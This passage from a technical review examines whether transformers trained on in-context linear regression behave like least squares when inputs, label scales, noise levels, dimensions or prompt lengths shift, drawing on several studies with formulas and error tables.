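Hill and colleagues designed a harder test. They kept the 12 layers, 20 dimensions and 40 examples of the earlier work but projected every training input onto a random 10-dimensional subspace. The task weights still varied in all 20 dimensions. They then tested the network on new prompts from the training subspace, the orthogonal 10-dimensional subspace, and the full space.

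Least squares works equally well in the training subspace and the orthogonal one, because a rotation turns one into the other, and rotating the inputs and weights together leaves its predictions unchanged. It becomes exact after 10 examples in either subspace and after 20 in the full space. The transformer performed well in the training subspace, but its error was far higher in the orthogonal one, and it also failed to generalise to the full space. Training two or three times as long made no appreciable difference, and a network trained with noisy labels had the same difficulty.

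The inputs in the orthogonal test have the same distribution of lengths as in training, so the test isolates the effect of new directions. When the inputs come from the full space, their average squared length also doubles, so part of the error could again come from the change in scale.

A third experiment moved gradually from one subspace to the other. If $P_A$ projects onto the training subspace and $P_B$ onto the orthogonal one, the blended input is

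$$t\,P_A x + (1-t)\,P_B x .$$

The error rose steadily as $t$ fell from 1 to 0, without a threshold at which the network suddenly broke down.

Least squares doesn't explain the transformer's predictions even if the network first drops the part of each input outside the training subspace. Hill and colleagues computed the error of that procedure on the blended prompts, and it differed from the transformer's, so the two make different predictions.

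The large gap to least squares on familiar inputs, which they also stress, is much weaker evidence than the failure on new directions. Their ridge regression baseline was also orders of magnitude less accurate than least squares, since any positive penalty causes some error on noiseless labels. With $\lambda = 1$, 20 dimensions and 40 examples, that error is about 0.004, several times the 0.0006 error of the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained. So the gap rules out an exact solver, but not an approximate one.

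### Could training have taught the network about the other directions?

The subspace experiment is open to a serious objection. Training changes the matrix that reads the inputs only in response to the vectors that pass through it. Every training input lay in the 10-dimensional subspace, and the padded labels, which pass through the same matrix, added one more direction. The gradient of the loss is therefore exactly zero in the remaining nine directions.

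The optimiser can still change the matrix slightly in those nine directions, because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately, but these changes don't systematically reduce the error. Inputs from the orthogonal subspace therefore reach the attention layers through a largely random map. Even a perfect regression solver in those layers might fail if its inputs arrived in a form it was never trained to handle.

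Hill and colleagues also began training with most coordinates set to zero, which could weaken the objection if they zeroed them after the projection. The inputs would then have left the subspace for the first 30,000 steps and provided some signal about the other directions. Zeroing the coordinates before the projection would have kept every input in the subspace.

A variant of the experiment avoids the problem by using inputs that cover all 20 dimensions, so the whole matrix receives a signal. The regression weights used in training lie in a 10-dimensional subspace. The network again failed when the weights came from the orthogonal subspace, and changing the training subspace to 5 or 15 dimensions did not help.

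Here, however, a network that had learnt the best predictor for its training tasks would also fail the test. If the regression weights in training always lie in one subspace, the best predictor projects the inputs onto it and solves for only 10 unknowns. When the test weights come from the orthogonal subspace, that predictor fits the labels using projected inputs that are unrelated to them. With 40 examples, its expected error is 34 per cent higher than that of predicting zero.

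Both versions establish that the trained network does not compute least squares on all data, which is the claim in the title *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They are weaker evidence about what the network computes internally. A more direct test would freeze the attention layers, retrain only the matrix that reads the inputs, and use inputs from the full space. If the error then fell to its usual level, the frozen layers would contain a regression procedure that did not depend on the original subspace.

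### A signature of familiar inputs

Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of the failure inside the network. Their metric, introduced earlier, uses the top two directions in which a prompt's representations vary just before the final output map. Only familiar prompts share these directions.

To turn this into a test, they measured how closely each prompt's top two directions matched a standard pair taken from 20 pooled prompts. They fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to these similarities and marked the region that should contain 95 per cent of familiar prompts. Over 20 repetitions, an average of 94 per cent of new prompts from the training subspace fell inside the region, compared with only 19 per cent of prompts from the orthogonal subspace. For a network trained on the full space, the figures were 91 and 93 per cent, which shows that the pattern depends on the training inputs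 and not on some peculiarity of the orthogonal subspace.

The prediction also depends mostly on the two directions. On familiar prompts, they account for about 90 per cent of the squared length of the output map's weight vector, compared with 35 per cent on prompts from the orthogonal subspace. Unfamiliar inputs therefore disturb the part of the representation that the network uses to make its prediction.

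If used to flag unfamiliar prompts, the test would miss about one in five, and this share varied considerably between repetitions. The test also does not show which algorithm the network uses, because a network with a general solver but a badly trained input map could lose the pattern just as easily as a network with no solver.

### Contexts altered on purpose

Random shifts can miss inputs on which two methods disagree strongly, so the adversarial study from the previous section searched for such inputs directly. The formulas for simple predictors show how changing a single input can make two methods' predictions diverge.

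A linear attention layer's prediction is a sum of the context labels, each weighted by the inner product of its input with the query. Adding a multiple of the query to the first context input, without changing any labels, therefore moves the prediction in proportion to the size of the addition. For a layer trained on 40 examples in 20 dimensions and a first label of typical size, adding a vector about three times as long as an ordinary input moves the prediction by one standard deviation of the labels. A longer vector can move it arbitrarily far in one direction.

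With least squares, the prediction instead goes to zero as the added vector gets longer. The altered input becomes very large and points in the direction of the query, but its label is unchanged. To fit that label, the estimate must be nearly zero along that direction.

Changing one label can move a least-squares prediction to any value, as long as that example has some influence on the prediction. If a transformer's predictions are easy to manipulate, that is not in itself evidence against least squares.

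### Why the results differ

Hill and colleagues suggest that the network did well on the earlier robustness tests because the shift occurred within the prompt, between the context and the query. That explanation fits only some of the tests, because Garg and colleagues also changed the whole prompt, using skewed variances or a random subspace, and the network still did well on most of those tests.

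The range of inputs seen in training is a better explanation. Garg and colleagues trained on inputs that varied in all 20 directions, so a test on a subspace only combined familiar directions in an unfamiliar way. Their training also included many badly conditioned contexts, on which the network had to reduce its error. Roughly a third of contexts with 20 examples are as badly conditioned as 40 inputs with the skewed variances could be.

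The overall size of the inputs, by contrast, hardly varied during training. The average squared length of 40 standard normal inputs has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1. Doubling the inputs raises the average to 80, which is 60 standard deviations away. The training loss did not depend on how well the model handled inputs that large, and its error on them rose. Much of this weakness disappeared when Hill and colleagues included several scales in training. Input directions that were entirely missing from training caused the most severe failure.

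The networks seem to have learnt a regression procedure that adapts to the shape of the context but relies on the directions and scale of the training inputs. A stored copy of least squares is an unlikely explanation for this pattern, because it would treat new shapes, sizes and directions alike. Memorised prompts are just as unlikely, since the network solved problems whose inputs had a structure absent from most of its training.

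## What happens when the labels change in scale?

Multiplying every label in a noiseless prompt by ten makes the problem no harder, because the examples still determine the rule. The predictions of least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent also grow tenfold. Naim and colleagues found that a transformer can be almost exact on familiar prompts and still fail to scale its predictions with the labels.

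### Coefficients outside the training range

The simplest problem Naim and colleagues studied is a straight line, $g(x) = a + bx$. In training, $a$, $b$ and $x$ were uniform between −1 and 1, and the labels had no noise. The network had 12 layers, 8 heads and a width of 256, like the one Garg and colleagues trained. For the tests, Naim and colleagues kept $x$ between −1 and 1 but drew $a$ and $b$ from between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. They left out the first two predictions in each prompt, because it takes two examples to determine a line.

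Larger coefficients produce larger labels, so the squared error needs a scale. The mean square of the target is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a+bx)^2\bigr] = \frac{\sigma^2}{3} + \frac{\sigma^2}{3}\cdot\frac13 = \frac{4\sigma^2}{9},$$

which is also the error of always predicting zero. The last two rows of the table are calculations, not measurements.

| Squared error | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
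|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
| The same, as a share of the target's mean square | 0.002% | 2% | 16% | 39% | 61% |
| Transformer retrained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 36.0 |
| Nadaraya–Watson regression | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 2.75 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer, cut off at ±2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 3.47 | 26.0 |
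| Best line with coefficients between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.19 | 5.69 | 32.4 |

Networks trained on polynomials of degree 2 to 6 had similar error curves, with errors between 29 and 38 at $\sigma = 10$. Naim and colleagues call the pattern a "cliff-shaped collapse". The relative error rises about a thousandfold between $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, so the cliff is clearest on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the relative error climbs gradually towards 100 per cent.

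The failure also occurred with 10-dimensional inputs and labels from random neural networks. Multiplying the labels by ten raised the error from 23 to 79 per cent of the labels' mean square. This is weaker evidence, since the transformer was already inaccurate on prompts like those it was trained on.

Naim and colleagues compared the transformer with kernel methods, which other researchers have proposed as an account of in-context learning. One of these, Nadaraya–Watson regression, averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to inputs near the query. Its error is about 2,500 times the transformer's at $\sigma = 1$, but a tenth of the transformer's at $\sigma = 10$. Relative to the size of the labels, the kernel methods' errors hardly change, although Naim and colleagues describe these methods as degrading smoothly. Nadaraya–Watson's error is 5 per cent of the target's mean square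 at $\sigma = 1$ and 6 per cent at $\sigma = 10$. Any method whose weights on the labels depend only on the inputs behaves this way, so the transformer's rising relative error is evidence against all such methods, including untested kernels.

### Does the network clip a correct answer?

The network might compute the right line but be unable to output large numbers. The largest possible label in training is $1 + 1 = 2$. As the table shows, a predictor that computed the exact answer and cut it off at ±2 would have errors close to the transformer's at every $\sigma$. The error curve therefore can't rule out a correct regression procedure with a limited output range.

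The curve is harder to reconcile with Bayesian prediction. A Bayes-optimal predictor's estimates stay within the training range, so its lines have coefficients between −1 and 1. Such lines have an error of at least $4(\sigma-1)^3/(9\sigma)$, reached by cutting off $a$ and $b$ separately at ±1. At $\sigma = 2$, this minimum is 0.22, more than five times the transformer's error. The network must therefore extrapolate to some lines steeper or higher than any in training.

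The label-scaling test described earlier doesn't settle the question either. Its ratio, $r(\alpha)$, is 1 when multiplying the labels by $\alpha$ also multiplies the average size of the predictions by $\alpha$. The transformer's ratio fell well below 1. This rules out the three textbook algorithms as descriptions of the whole calculation, but exact regression followed by a cut-off at ±2 would also give a low ratio, about 0.32 at $\alpha = 10$. The squared errors from this test add little, because multiplying the labels by $\alpha$ is the same as drawing the coefficients from $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$, as the first experiment did.

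### Boundary values

The idea of a limited output comes from an earlier study of straight lines, *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained more than 30 networks and found that the networks' predictions stopped at what they call boundary values. When inputs and coefficients ranged from −5 to 5 in training, the largest possible label was $5 \times 5 + 5 = 30$. Given examples of $g(x) = 9x$, whose slope was also outside the training range, the largest network's predictions followed the line up to about ±30 and then became flat. For still larger targets, the predictions became erratic.

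Networks trained on normally distributed inputs and coefficients also had a limit on the size of their predictions, even though the normal distribution has no largest value. For $g(x) = 10x$, predictions stopped near ±13.7 with 12 layers and ±12 with 6. When the standard deviation of the coefficients tripled, the 12-layer network's error was only 1.6 per cent of the target's mean square, but at ten times the original value it was 37 per cent. With 18 layers, the error was 32 per cent. Simply averaging the labels of the three nearest inputs gave an error of 2 per cent, and it beat every network trained on normal data once the standard deviation reached 4.

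After the same threefold increase, the network trained on uniform coefficients had an error of 16 per cent. A network may therefore handle increases in scale better if its training distribution has no sharp cutoff, though the two papers' test distributions also differ.

### The final normalisation

Naim and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that the networks memorise the largest and smallest labels. The later paper gives an architectural reason for a limit. Just before the output map, a last layer normalisation standardises the vector, multiplies its entries by trained numbers $\gamma$ and adds trained numbers $\beta$. For a network of width 256, the result has length at most

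$$16\,\max_i|\gamma_i| + \|\beta\| ,$$

since $\sqrt{256} = 16$. The prediction is a fixed linear function of this vector, so it can't exceed some number $B$, whatever the prompt contains. No such network can follow a sloping line forever. But the theorem does not explain why predictions level off near the largest training label, since larger output weights would raise $B$.

Naim and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the final normalisation. Removing it from a trained network raised the error to 434 even at $\sigma = 1$, but that network's output map had been trained only on normalised vectors. A network trained without it from the start was more accurate than the original on familiar prompts and failed in much the same way on larger coefficients. Its ratio $r(\alpha)$ also fell well below 1. Retraining with $\gamma$ fixed at 2 didn't help either. They conclude that the original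 network was not merely clipping a correct internal answer.

However, removing the final normalisation lifts the limit on predictions only for large queries, not for large labels. Every attention and feed-forward block still normalises the vectors it reads. Attention averages values computed from these vectors, so what it adds at the query's position stays bounded however large the labels become, and the same is true of the feed-forward blocks. Only the query's own embedding can grow without limit, and it contains no labels, so the retrained network still has a largest possible prediction for any fixed query.

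A toy example shows how normalisation can lose the scale of the labels. Suppose a position holds the vector $(t, 1)$, where $t$ is the label, and a block divides it by its length. The first entry becomes 0.707 for $t = 1$ and 0.894 for $t = 2$, which are easy to tell apart. For $t = 10$ and $t = 20$, it becomes 0.995 and 0.999. A later layer would have to be extremely sensitive to recover the difference, and training on labels below 2 does not require that sensitivity.

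The failure also occurs without normalisation. Naim and colleagues built another regressor, with neither attention nor normalisation, that passes each example through a small network, averages the results and combines the average with the query. Its error was 0.00007 on prompts like those in training, 0.26 at $\sigma = 2$ and 42 at $\sigma = 10$. A flexible network can fit the training range closely without learning how its answers should scale outside that range.

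### Concentrated attention

The other proposed cause is that attention uses too few of the examples. If the highest attention score exceeds the next by $\Delta$, the softmax gives that position at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

of the weight, where $n$ is the number of positions. With 40 positions, a gap of 5 puts at least 79 per cent of the weight on one of them. Naim and colleagues measure concentration by the effective context size, $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, where $a_j$ are the attention weights. It equals $n$ for uniform attention and 1 when a single position receives everything. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, give 1.85.

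When the query came from a range nine times as wide as in training, the average effective context size in the first layer fell to about 1.8. The 2024 paper found that attention in the last layer was spread almost evenly over most of the context. The two observations can both be true because they concern different layers.

Naim and colleagues also analyse a simplified attention layer without normalisation or positional encodings. As the query $x$ grows, the layer's output approaches $x\,a_p + b$, where the slope $a_p$ depends on the trained weights and the number of examples. Unlike the slope of a regression line, $a_p$ does not depend on the examples' values.

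They then tried to spread the attention out. Dividing a trained network's attention scores by 2 left its error at $\sigma = 10$ at about 30, and making the attention weights nearly equal raised it to 41. Networks trained from scratch with flatter softmax attention, linear attention or three other variants all had errors of at most 0.0001 on familiar prompts and between 28 and 38 at $\sigma = 10$. So networks can fail on large labels even without concentrated softmax attention.

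These interventions provide less evidence about the original diagnosis, because Naim and colleagues measured the concentration of attention with distant queries and ordinary labels but tested the remedies with ordinary queries and large labels. Flatter attention might still help with distant queries.

In theory, the predictions of a single linear attention layer scale exactly with the labels once training has removed the unwanted terms. The failure of the linear attention variant doesn't contradict this, because the variant has 12 layers, with normalisation and feed-forward blocks between the attention steps that destroy the linearity. The theory matches simpler networks better. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024) reports that a linear transformer trained on diverse tasks stayed accurate when the tasks shifted, but not when the covariance of the inputs shifted.

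Changing the mean or direction of the weight vectors is a different kind of shift. For a single linear attention layer trained on standard normal inputs, the expected error on such inputs is proportional to $\|w\|^2$, so it depends only on the length of the weight vector $w$. In large networks, the error can also depend on direction, as it did for Hill and colleagues' transformer when the test weights were orthogonal to all its training tasks.

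### Building the scale into the procedure

If large labels are the problem, an experimenter can shrink them before they reach the network. Naim and colleagues divided each prompt's labels by their scale, then multiplied the prediction by the same scale. This improved the results for much larger coefficients but made them worse on and near the training range, with an error of 0.10 at $\sigma = 1$.

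If the scale is proportional to the context's labels, this procedure passes the scaling test automatically, and its relative error must be the same at every $\sigma$. An error of 0.10 is 22 per cent of the target's mean square at $\sigma = 1$. The same percentage would give an error of about 0.4 at $\sigma = 2$, which is ten times the original network's error, and about 10 at $\sigma = 10$, well below the original network's 27. These figures agree with the reported pattern. They also suggest that the remaining problem is accuracy rather than scale, although normalised prompts should be no harder to solve.

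A hybrid network handled the change in scale much better. Its transformer receives only the inputs and turns each one into 16 features, and a built-in ridge regression then fits the labels. The error was 0.0007 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.08 at $\sigma = 10$, in both cases about 0.2 per cent of the target's mean square. However, the hybrid is about 80 times less accurate than the ordinary transformer on familiar prompts. Its robustness also does not show that training discovers regression, because the designers supplied the regression step.

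### Is an unlimited range a fair test?

Naim and colleagues distinguish two standards for in-context learning. The in-distribution standard requires an error below a tolerance $\epsilon$ when the function, the examples and the query all come from the training distribution. The distribution-independent standard applies the same tolerance to every query and every context that determines the function. Their transformers met only the in-distribution standard.

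Taken literally, the second standard is too strict for any computer to meet. Least squares in ordinary double precision has a relative rounding error of around $10^{-16}$ at best, so an answer of $10^{20}$ can be wrong by about 10,000, far above any sensible fixed tolerance. Standard transformers also fail this standard by the boundedness theorem, so no experiment is needed. A fairer test would allow errors in proportion to the labels and state the range in advance. The network fails that test too, because doubling the range of the coefficients makes its relative error a thousand times larger. Its failure under such moderate changes is better evidence against a general algorithm than its behaviour as the labels grow without bound.

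A network trained on inputs between 0 and 1 also failed on inputs between −1 and 0. These have the same magnitudes, so large numbers are not the only cause of failure.

Widening the training range of inputs and coefficients to between −5 and 5 cut the error at $\sigma = 10$ from 27 to 1.61, which is 3.6 per cent of the target's mean square. A limit at the largest training label can't explain the remaining error, because the training labels went up to 30 and the test labels never exceeded 20.

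But training on wider ranges increased the error at $\sigma = 1$, which was 0.01 for this network, 0.13 for one trained on −10 to 10, and 2,218 for one trained on −100 to 100. Naim and colleagues had described such results in 2024 as a dilemma between precision and generality. The dilemma comes partly from the squared-error loss. If inputs and coefficients range from $-A$ to $A$, the training labels have a mean square of $A^4/9 + A^2/3$, which is about 11 million for $A = 100$. Each network's error is only 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of the mean square of its own training labels, so reducing it would hardly have lowered the training loss.

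## What happens when the noise, the dimension or the number of examples changes?

Noise, extra dimensions and fewer examples make regression harder for every method, so a network's error on such prompts is hard to interpret unless we know how much each candidate algorithm's error would rise. With noisy labels, the expected error of least squares follows an unusually distinctive pattern.

### The error peak of least squares

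Garg and colleagues trained their 20-dimensional network without noise, then tested it on labels with normal noise of variance 1, which is 5 per cent of the variance of the noiseless labels. On these prompts, the expected squared error of least squares, divided by $d$ and measured against the noiseless answer, is

$$1-\frac{n}{d}+\frac{\sigma^2 n}{d\,(d-n-1)} \;\text{ for } n<d-1, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d-1} \;\text{ for } n>d+1 ,$$

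and it is infinite for the three values of $n$ in between. The table compares it with ridge regression at the right penalty, $\lambda = 1$. The ridge figures come from an approximation for large $d$.

| Examples | 10 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.0 | infinite | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.053 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.046 |

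With 20 examples, least squares fits every label exactly, including its noise. The inputs vary little along some direction, where the eigenvalue $s$ of $X^\top X$ is typically around 0.015. Noise adds $\sigma^2/s$, or about 67, to the squared error of the weights along that direction. With more examples, the inputs vary more along every direction and the noise averages out. This rise and second fall in the error is called double descent.

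Both errors peaked near 20 examples, and the network's error closely tracked that of least squares everywhere else. The shared peak is good evidence that the network behaves like least squares. Any two accurate predictors must agree, but they need not make the same large error, especially on prompts unlike those in training. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty and a single well-tuned gradient step both lack the peak.

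With up to 20 examples, some weight vector fits the noisy labels exactly, so the context could in principle have occurred in training. With more than 20, no weight vector fits them all, and training included no such contexts. The network's error still falls after the peak, so its predictions must combine information from more than 20 examples. A method that solved for $w$ from the first 20 examples and ignored the rest would be perfect on noiseless prompts, but here its error would stay at the peak.

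The peak doesn't distinguish least squares from other methods that nearly invert $X^\top X$, such as Newton's iteration or a long run of gradient descent. Its height also depends on how precisely the method does the inversion. On noiseless prompts with 20 examples, the network's error was 0.02, about what ridge regression would have with a penalty of a few hundredths. By a rough calculation, ridge regression with that penalty would show a peak at noise variance 1, with an error of 0.6 to 1 on 20 examples compared with 0.4 on 15. At noise variance 0.25, it would show no peak, because the error would be about 0.2 on 20 examples and 0.3 on 15.

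That may explain a conflicting result. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, tested a network of the same size, also trained without noise. They report that least squares made large errors near 20 examples while the network's accuracy kept improving. Their noise had standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and at the two smaller levels a slightly imprecise solver should have little or no peak. At the largest level, the two papers seem to disagree. Training may also have differed, since Cheng and colleagues describe a dataset of 10,000 prompts with 100 examples each. The peak remains a finding about one network until someone repeats the test on several.

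### The cost of a frozen penalty

A network trained on noisy labels may store a penalty that suits its training noise. Suppose the problem has one dimension, the task weight has variance 1, and the training noise has variance 0.25, so that training fixes $\lambda = 0.25$. The noise variance then rises to 4. For $\sum x_i^2 = 10$, ridge regression multiplies the least squares estimate by $10/10.25 = 0.976$, and the expected squared error of the weight is

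$$(1-0.976)^2 + 0.976^2 \times \frac{4}{10} = 0.381 .$$

With the right penalty, $\lambda = 4$, the error would be 0.286.

| $\sum x_i^2$ | Frozen λ = 0.25 | Right λ = 4 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0.381 | 0.286 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 0.0398 | 0.0385 | 0.0400 |

The wrong penalty greatly increases the error in short contexts, where the frozen predictor does worse than always predicting zero, but barely increases it in long ones. The opposite mistake, a penalty that is too large, can increase the error by a larger factor. If training fixes $\lambda = 4$ and the noise variance drops to 0.25, the error at $\sum x_i^2 = 10$ is 0.094, compared with 0.024 for the correct penalty.

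Cheng and colleagues found a pattern that partly fits this. They trained networks at noise levels from 0 to 1 and tested each one at several levels. When the standard deviation of the test noise was below 0.5, the training noise made little difference to the larger networks. Above 0.5, networks trained with more noise were clearly better. A three-layer network trained with heavy noise lost accuracy on clean labels, but the larger networks did not, so they may have been capable of distinguishing clean labels from noisy ones.

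Transformers also resemble Newton's iteration when the data contain a little noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, Fu and colleagues again found that the matching number of Newton steps rose linearly with depth, this time with the iteration applied to the ridge matrix $X^\top X + \lambda I$. Noise that small barely changes the right answer at most context lengths, so the experiment is a weak test of the ridge penalty.

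### Other kinds of noise

Cheng and colleagues also varied the form of the noise. For each form, they estimated the highest noise level $\sigma$ at which the network still did about as well as without noise. This threshold was 0.45 for normal noise, 1.10 for uniform noise and 0.23 for multiplicative noise, which replaces a label $y$ with $y(1+\varepsilon)$. Cheng and colleagues suggest that transformers may not generalise well to unusual forms of noise.

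For multiplicative noise, a simpler explanation may be that the network received much more noise than in the other tests. The labels have variance 20, so $\sigma = 0.23$ adds noise with a variance of $0.23^2 \times 20 = 1.06$, and at $\sigma = 1$ the noise is as large as the signal. The difference between normal and uniform noise is harder to explain. With standard normal inputs, the expected error of least squares depends on independent noise only through its mean square, so the two thresholds should nearly agree. Either the network responds to the shape of the noise distribution or the estimates are very rough.

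In another test, they corrupted only 1 to 16 of the labels, some severely, and the transformer was more stable than least squares and the other baselines. A limit on the network's output, as in the previous section, could explain this even if the network doesn't detect outliers. If the largest setting, $\sigma = 100$, has the same meaning as in the main tests, the corrupted labels are around 10,000. A label that large can shift the least squares predictions a long way, but it can't push a network's predictions past the limit on its output.

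### Can a network infer the noise level?

When the noise level varies from prompt to prompt in training, no single ridge penalty is best for every prompt. The Bayes-optimal predictor averages the ridge predictions for all possible noise levels, weighted by each level's probability given the context. With more examples than dimensions, the main evidence about the noise level is the least-squares residuals. The sum of their squares divided by $n-d$ is an unbiased estimate of $\sigma^2$, but with 20 examples in 10 dimensions, its standard deviation is 45 per cent of the true value. With $n \le d$, the residuals are all zero, and only the overall size of the labels provides weak evidence about the noise level.

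Bai and colleagues trained one transformer on prompts whose noise had a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5, so the best ridge penalty is 25 times as large at the higher noise level. With 20 examples, the network came close to the Bayes error at both levels and did better than ridge regression with any single fixed penalty. Networks trained at only one level were nearly optimal at that level and worse at the other. The network trained on both must therefore adjust its predictions to the noise in the prompt.

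How it does so is less clear. The construction by Bai and colleagues tests several penalties on held-out examples, and it needs a number of heads proportional to the number $K$ of noise levels. Its excess error over the Bayes-optimal predictor is of order $(\log K/n)^{1/3}$, so halving that bound takes eight times as many examples. Reordering the examples would help to distinguish this construction from the Bayes-optimal average, which ignores their order, because the construction treats held-out examples differently from the rest.

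In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024), Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues trained networks with one to seven layers of linear attention on prompts with 20 examples in 10 dimensions. They drew a new noise level for each prompt, either uniformly between 0 and a maximum or from a short list. The table gives the networks' excess loss over ridge regression given the true noise level.

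| Method | σ up to 1 | σ up to 3 | σ up to 7 | σ is 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD++, 7 layers | 0.009 | 0.161 | 0.530 | 0.222 |
| Ridge regression, one fixed penalty | 0.009 | 0.161 | 0.530 | 0.222 |
| Unrestricted linear attention, 7 layers | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.010 |
| Ridge regression, noise estimated from residuals | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.092 | 0.051 |
| The same, with two tuned corrections | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.021 |

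GD++, the method that matched deep linear networks on noiseless data, does exactly as well as ridge regression with a fixed penalty. This is because the weight GD++ gives each label depends only on the inputs, which contain no information about the noise. The best predictor of this kind is ridge regression with the average noise variance as its penalty, and adding layers can't improve on it.

The unrestricted networks use the two terms that GD++ leaves out. One multiplies every label, including the prediction, by a factor that depends on the sum of the squared labels. Once an earlier layer has removed most of the signal, that sum measures the noise, and a negative coefficient shrinks the prediction more when the noise is greater. The other term changes the inputs in proportion to their labels. In the next layer, this roughly shortens the gradient step when the residuals are large. With a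 single layer, all the variants had nearly the same loss, as expected, because a sign symmetry removes these terms.

These networks estimate the noise from the context, as both their weights and their predictions show, but how they use the estimate can depend on the noise levels in training. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for two noise levels when the context is very long. In their simplified setting, the right factor is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, but two layers can only produce $c + b\sigma^2$. Matching the right factors at $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$, which are 0.5 and 0.1, gives $0.55 - 0.05\sigma^2$. At $\sigma = 2$ this is 0.35 instead of 0.2, and at $\sigma = 5$ it is −0.7 instead of 0.04, so the prediction has the wrong sign.

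Trained networks had a milder version of this problem. Networks with full weight matrices beat those with diagonal ones on prompts with $\sigma$ equal to 1 or 3, but did worse at noise levels absent from training. The baselines don't include the Bayes-optimal average over noise levels, so the table doesn't show how much room for improvement remains.

### Correcting for noise from outside

Demir and Doğan adjust the attention temperature for rescaled inputs, but adjusting it can also correct for noise, which matters most in short contexts. With as many examples as dimensions, their one-layer model's predictions moved further from the Bayes-optimal ones as the noise increased, and they report that the best temperature eliminated this difference.

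Their formula suggests that most of this correction has little to do with the noise shift. For standard normal inputs and weights, the best temperature is $1 + (\sigma^2 + d)/l$, where $l$ is the length of the sequence. With $d = l = 50$, it is 2.0 at the training noise of 0.01 and only 2.5 at a noise variance of 25. The value of 2.0 corrects for a short context, because Demir and Doğan set the model's weights by a formula that suits long contexts. A single layer is also well suited to heavy noise, because once $\lambda$ is much larger than the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$, ridge regression is close to $X^\top y/\lambda$, which is one gradient step.

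They tried the same idea on Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta, with wrong labels on some of the example questions in its prompt. Here too, the best temperature rose with the share of wrong labels.

### Fewer dimensions, or more

A network can handle problems with fewer active dimensions than in training. In the subspace test described earlier, the 20-dimensional network of Garg and colleagues solved 10-dimensional problems accurately once it had about 10 examples. However, they rescaled the inputs to their usual length. Setting the last ten coordinates to zero without rescaling would shorten the inputs to 0.71 times their usual length, and this network was sensitive to scale. Its training included such short, padded inputs only in the first 30,000 of 500,000 steps.

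Adding noise would make the subspace test sharper. The error of least squares peaks when the number of examples equals the number of active dimensions, so the peak should move from 20 examples to 10. A network that had learnt to treat the 20th example as special would keep its peak at 20.

The network can't take inputs with more dimensions than it was built for. The linear map that reads them has one column for each coordinate, so a 21st coordinate has no weights. The least-squares formula, by contrast, works in any number of dimensions. Leaving out the extra coordinate doesn't help much, because its contribution to the labels then acts as noise of variance 1, as in the test above. The closest experiment is the earlier test in which Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on half of its input directions and then tested it on all of them.

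### Training afresh in higher dimensions

Training a new network for each dimension tests what a network of a given size can learn, not whether a learnt procedure generalises. Garg and colleagues found that the error after $2d$ examples rises with the dimension and falls with the network's size.

The rise must come from the network or its training, because the problems don't get harder. With $2d$ examples and no noise, least squares is exact in any dimension. The condition number of $X^\top X$ also stays near 30, so an iterative solver with a fixed number of steps would have about the same relative error at $d = 10$ and $d = 50$. One possible cause is the network's width. Each attention head has 32 dimensions in all three network sizes, so a single head can't compute the full inner product of two 50-dimensional inputs, and the computation has to be split across several heads.

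With noisy labels, increasing the model's size beyond 1.2 million parameters barely reduced the error, which was already close to that of least squares. The noise variance in this test was $d/20$, which gives least squares a normalised error between 0.051 and 0.056 in every dimension. An error that large makes it hard to see an improvement of a few thousandths in the solver.

Cheng and colleagues trained networks on 3, 5 and 10 dimensions and tested them with noise. The errors were similar in 3 and 5 dimensions but much larger in 10, which they attribute to limited capacity and harder training. But they compared the networks at the same number of examples, not the same number of examples per dimension, $n/d$. A perfect least-squares solver would have shown a similar pattern, since with 20 examples and noise variance 1 its normalised errors are 0.063, 0.071 and 0.111 in 3, 5 and 10 dimensions.

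### Shorter and longer prompts

A network trained in the style of Garg and colleagues has a loss that weights every prompt length from 0 to 40 examples equally, so shortening the prompt is not a distribution shift. Lengthening it beyond 40 examples is a shift, and there is little evidence on how deep softmax networks perform there. The errors reported above for their 20-dimensional network all come from contexts of at most 40 examples, so they don't show whether its error would keep falling, level off or rise at 80 examples.

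Position encoding can prevent a model from handling more examples than it saw in training. Models of the GPT-2 type add a learned vector to each position in the sequence. Each pair takes two positions, so the query is at position 81 after 40 examples and at position 83 after 41. Training sequences of 41 pairs fill only 82 positions, so training never adjusted the vector for position 83, if the network has one at all. The model could therefore fail there because of the encoding alone, even if the rest of the network contained a perfect solver. Position vectors also let a network store constants that depend on the context length. For example, it could have a suitable step size for each length up to 40 and none for longer contexts.

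Linear attention without position encodings accepts prompts of any length, but how it behaves at different lengths depends on whether the layer sums or averages its terms. The table gives the calculated error, as a share of the labels' variance, for a single layer trained on prompts of 20 noiseless examples in 10 dimensions.

| Test examples | Layer that sums | Layer that averages | Best step for that length |
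|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
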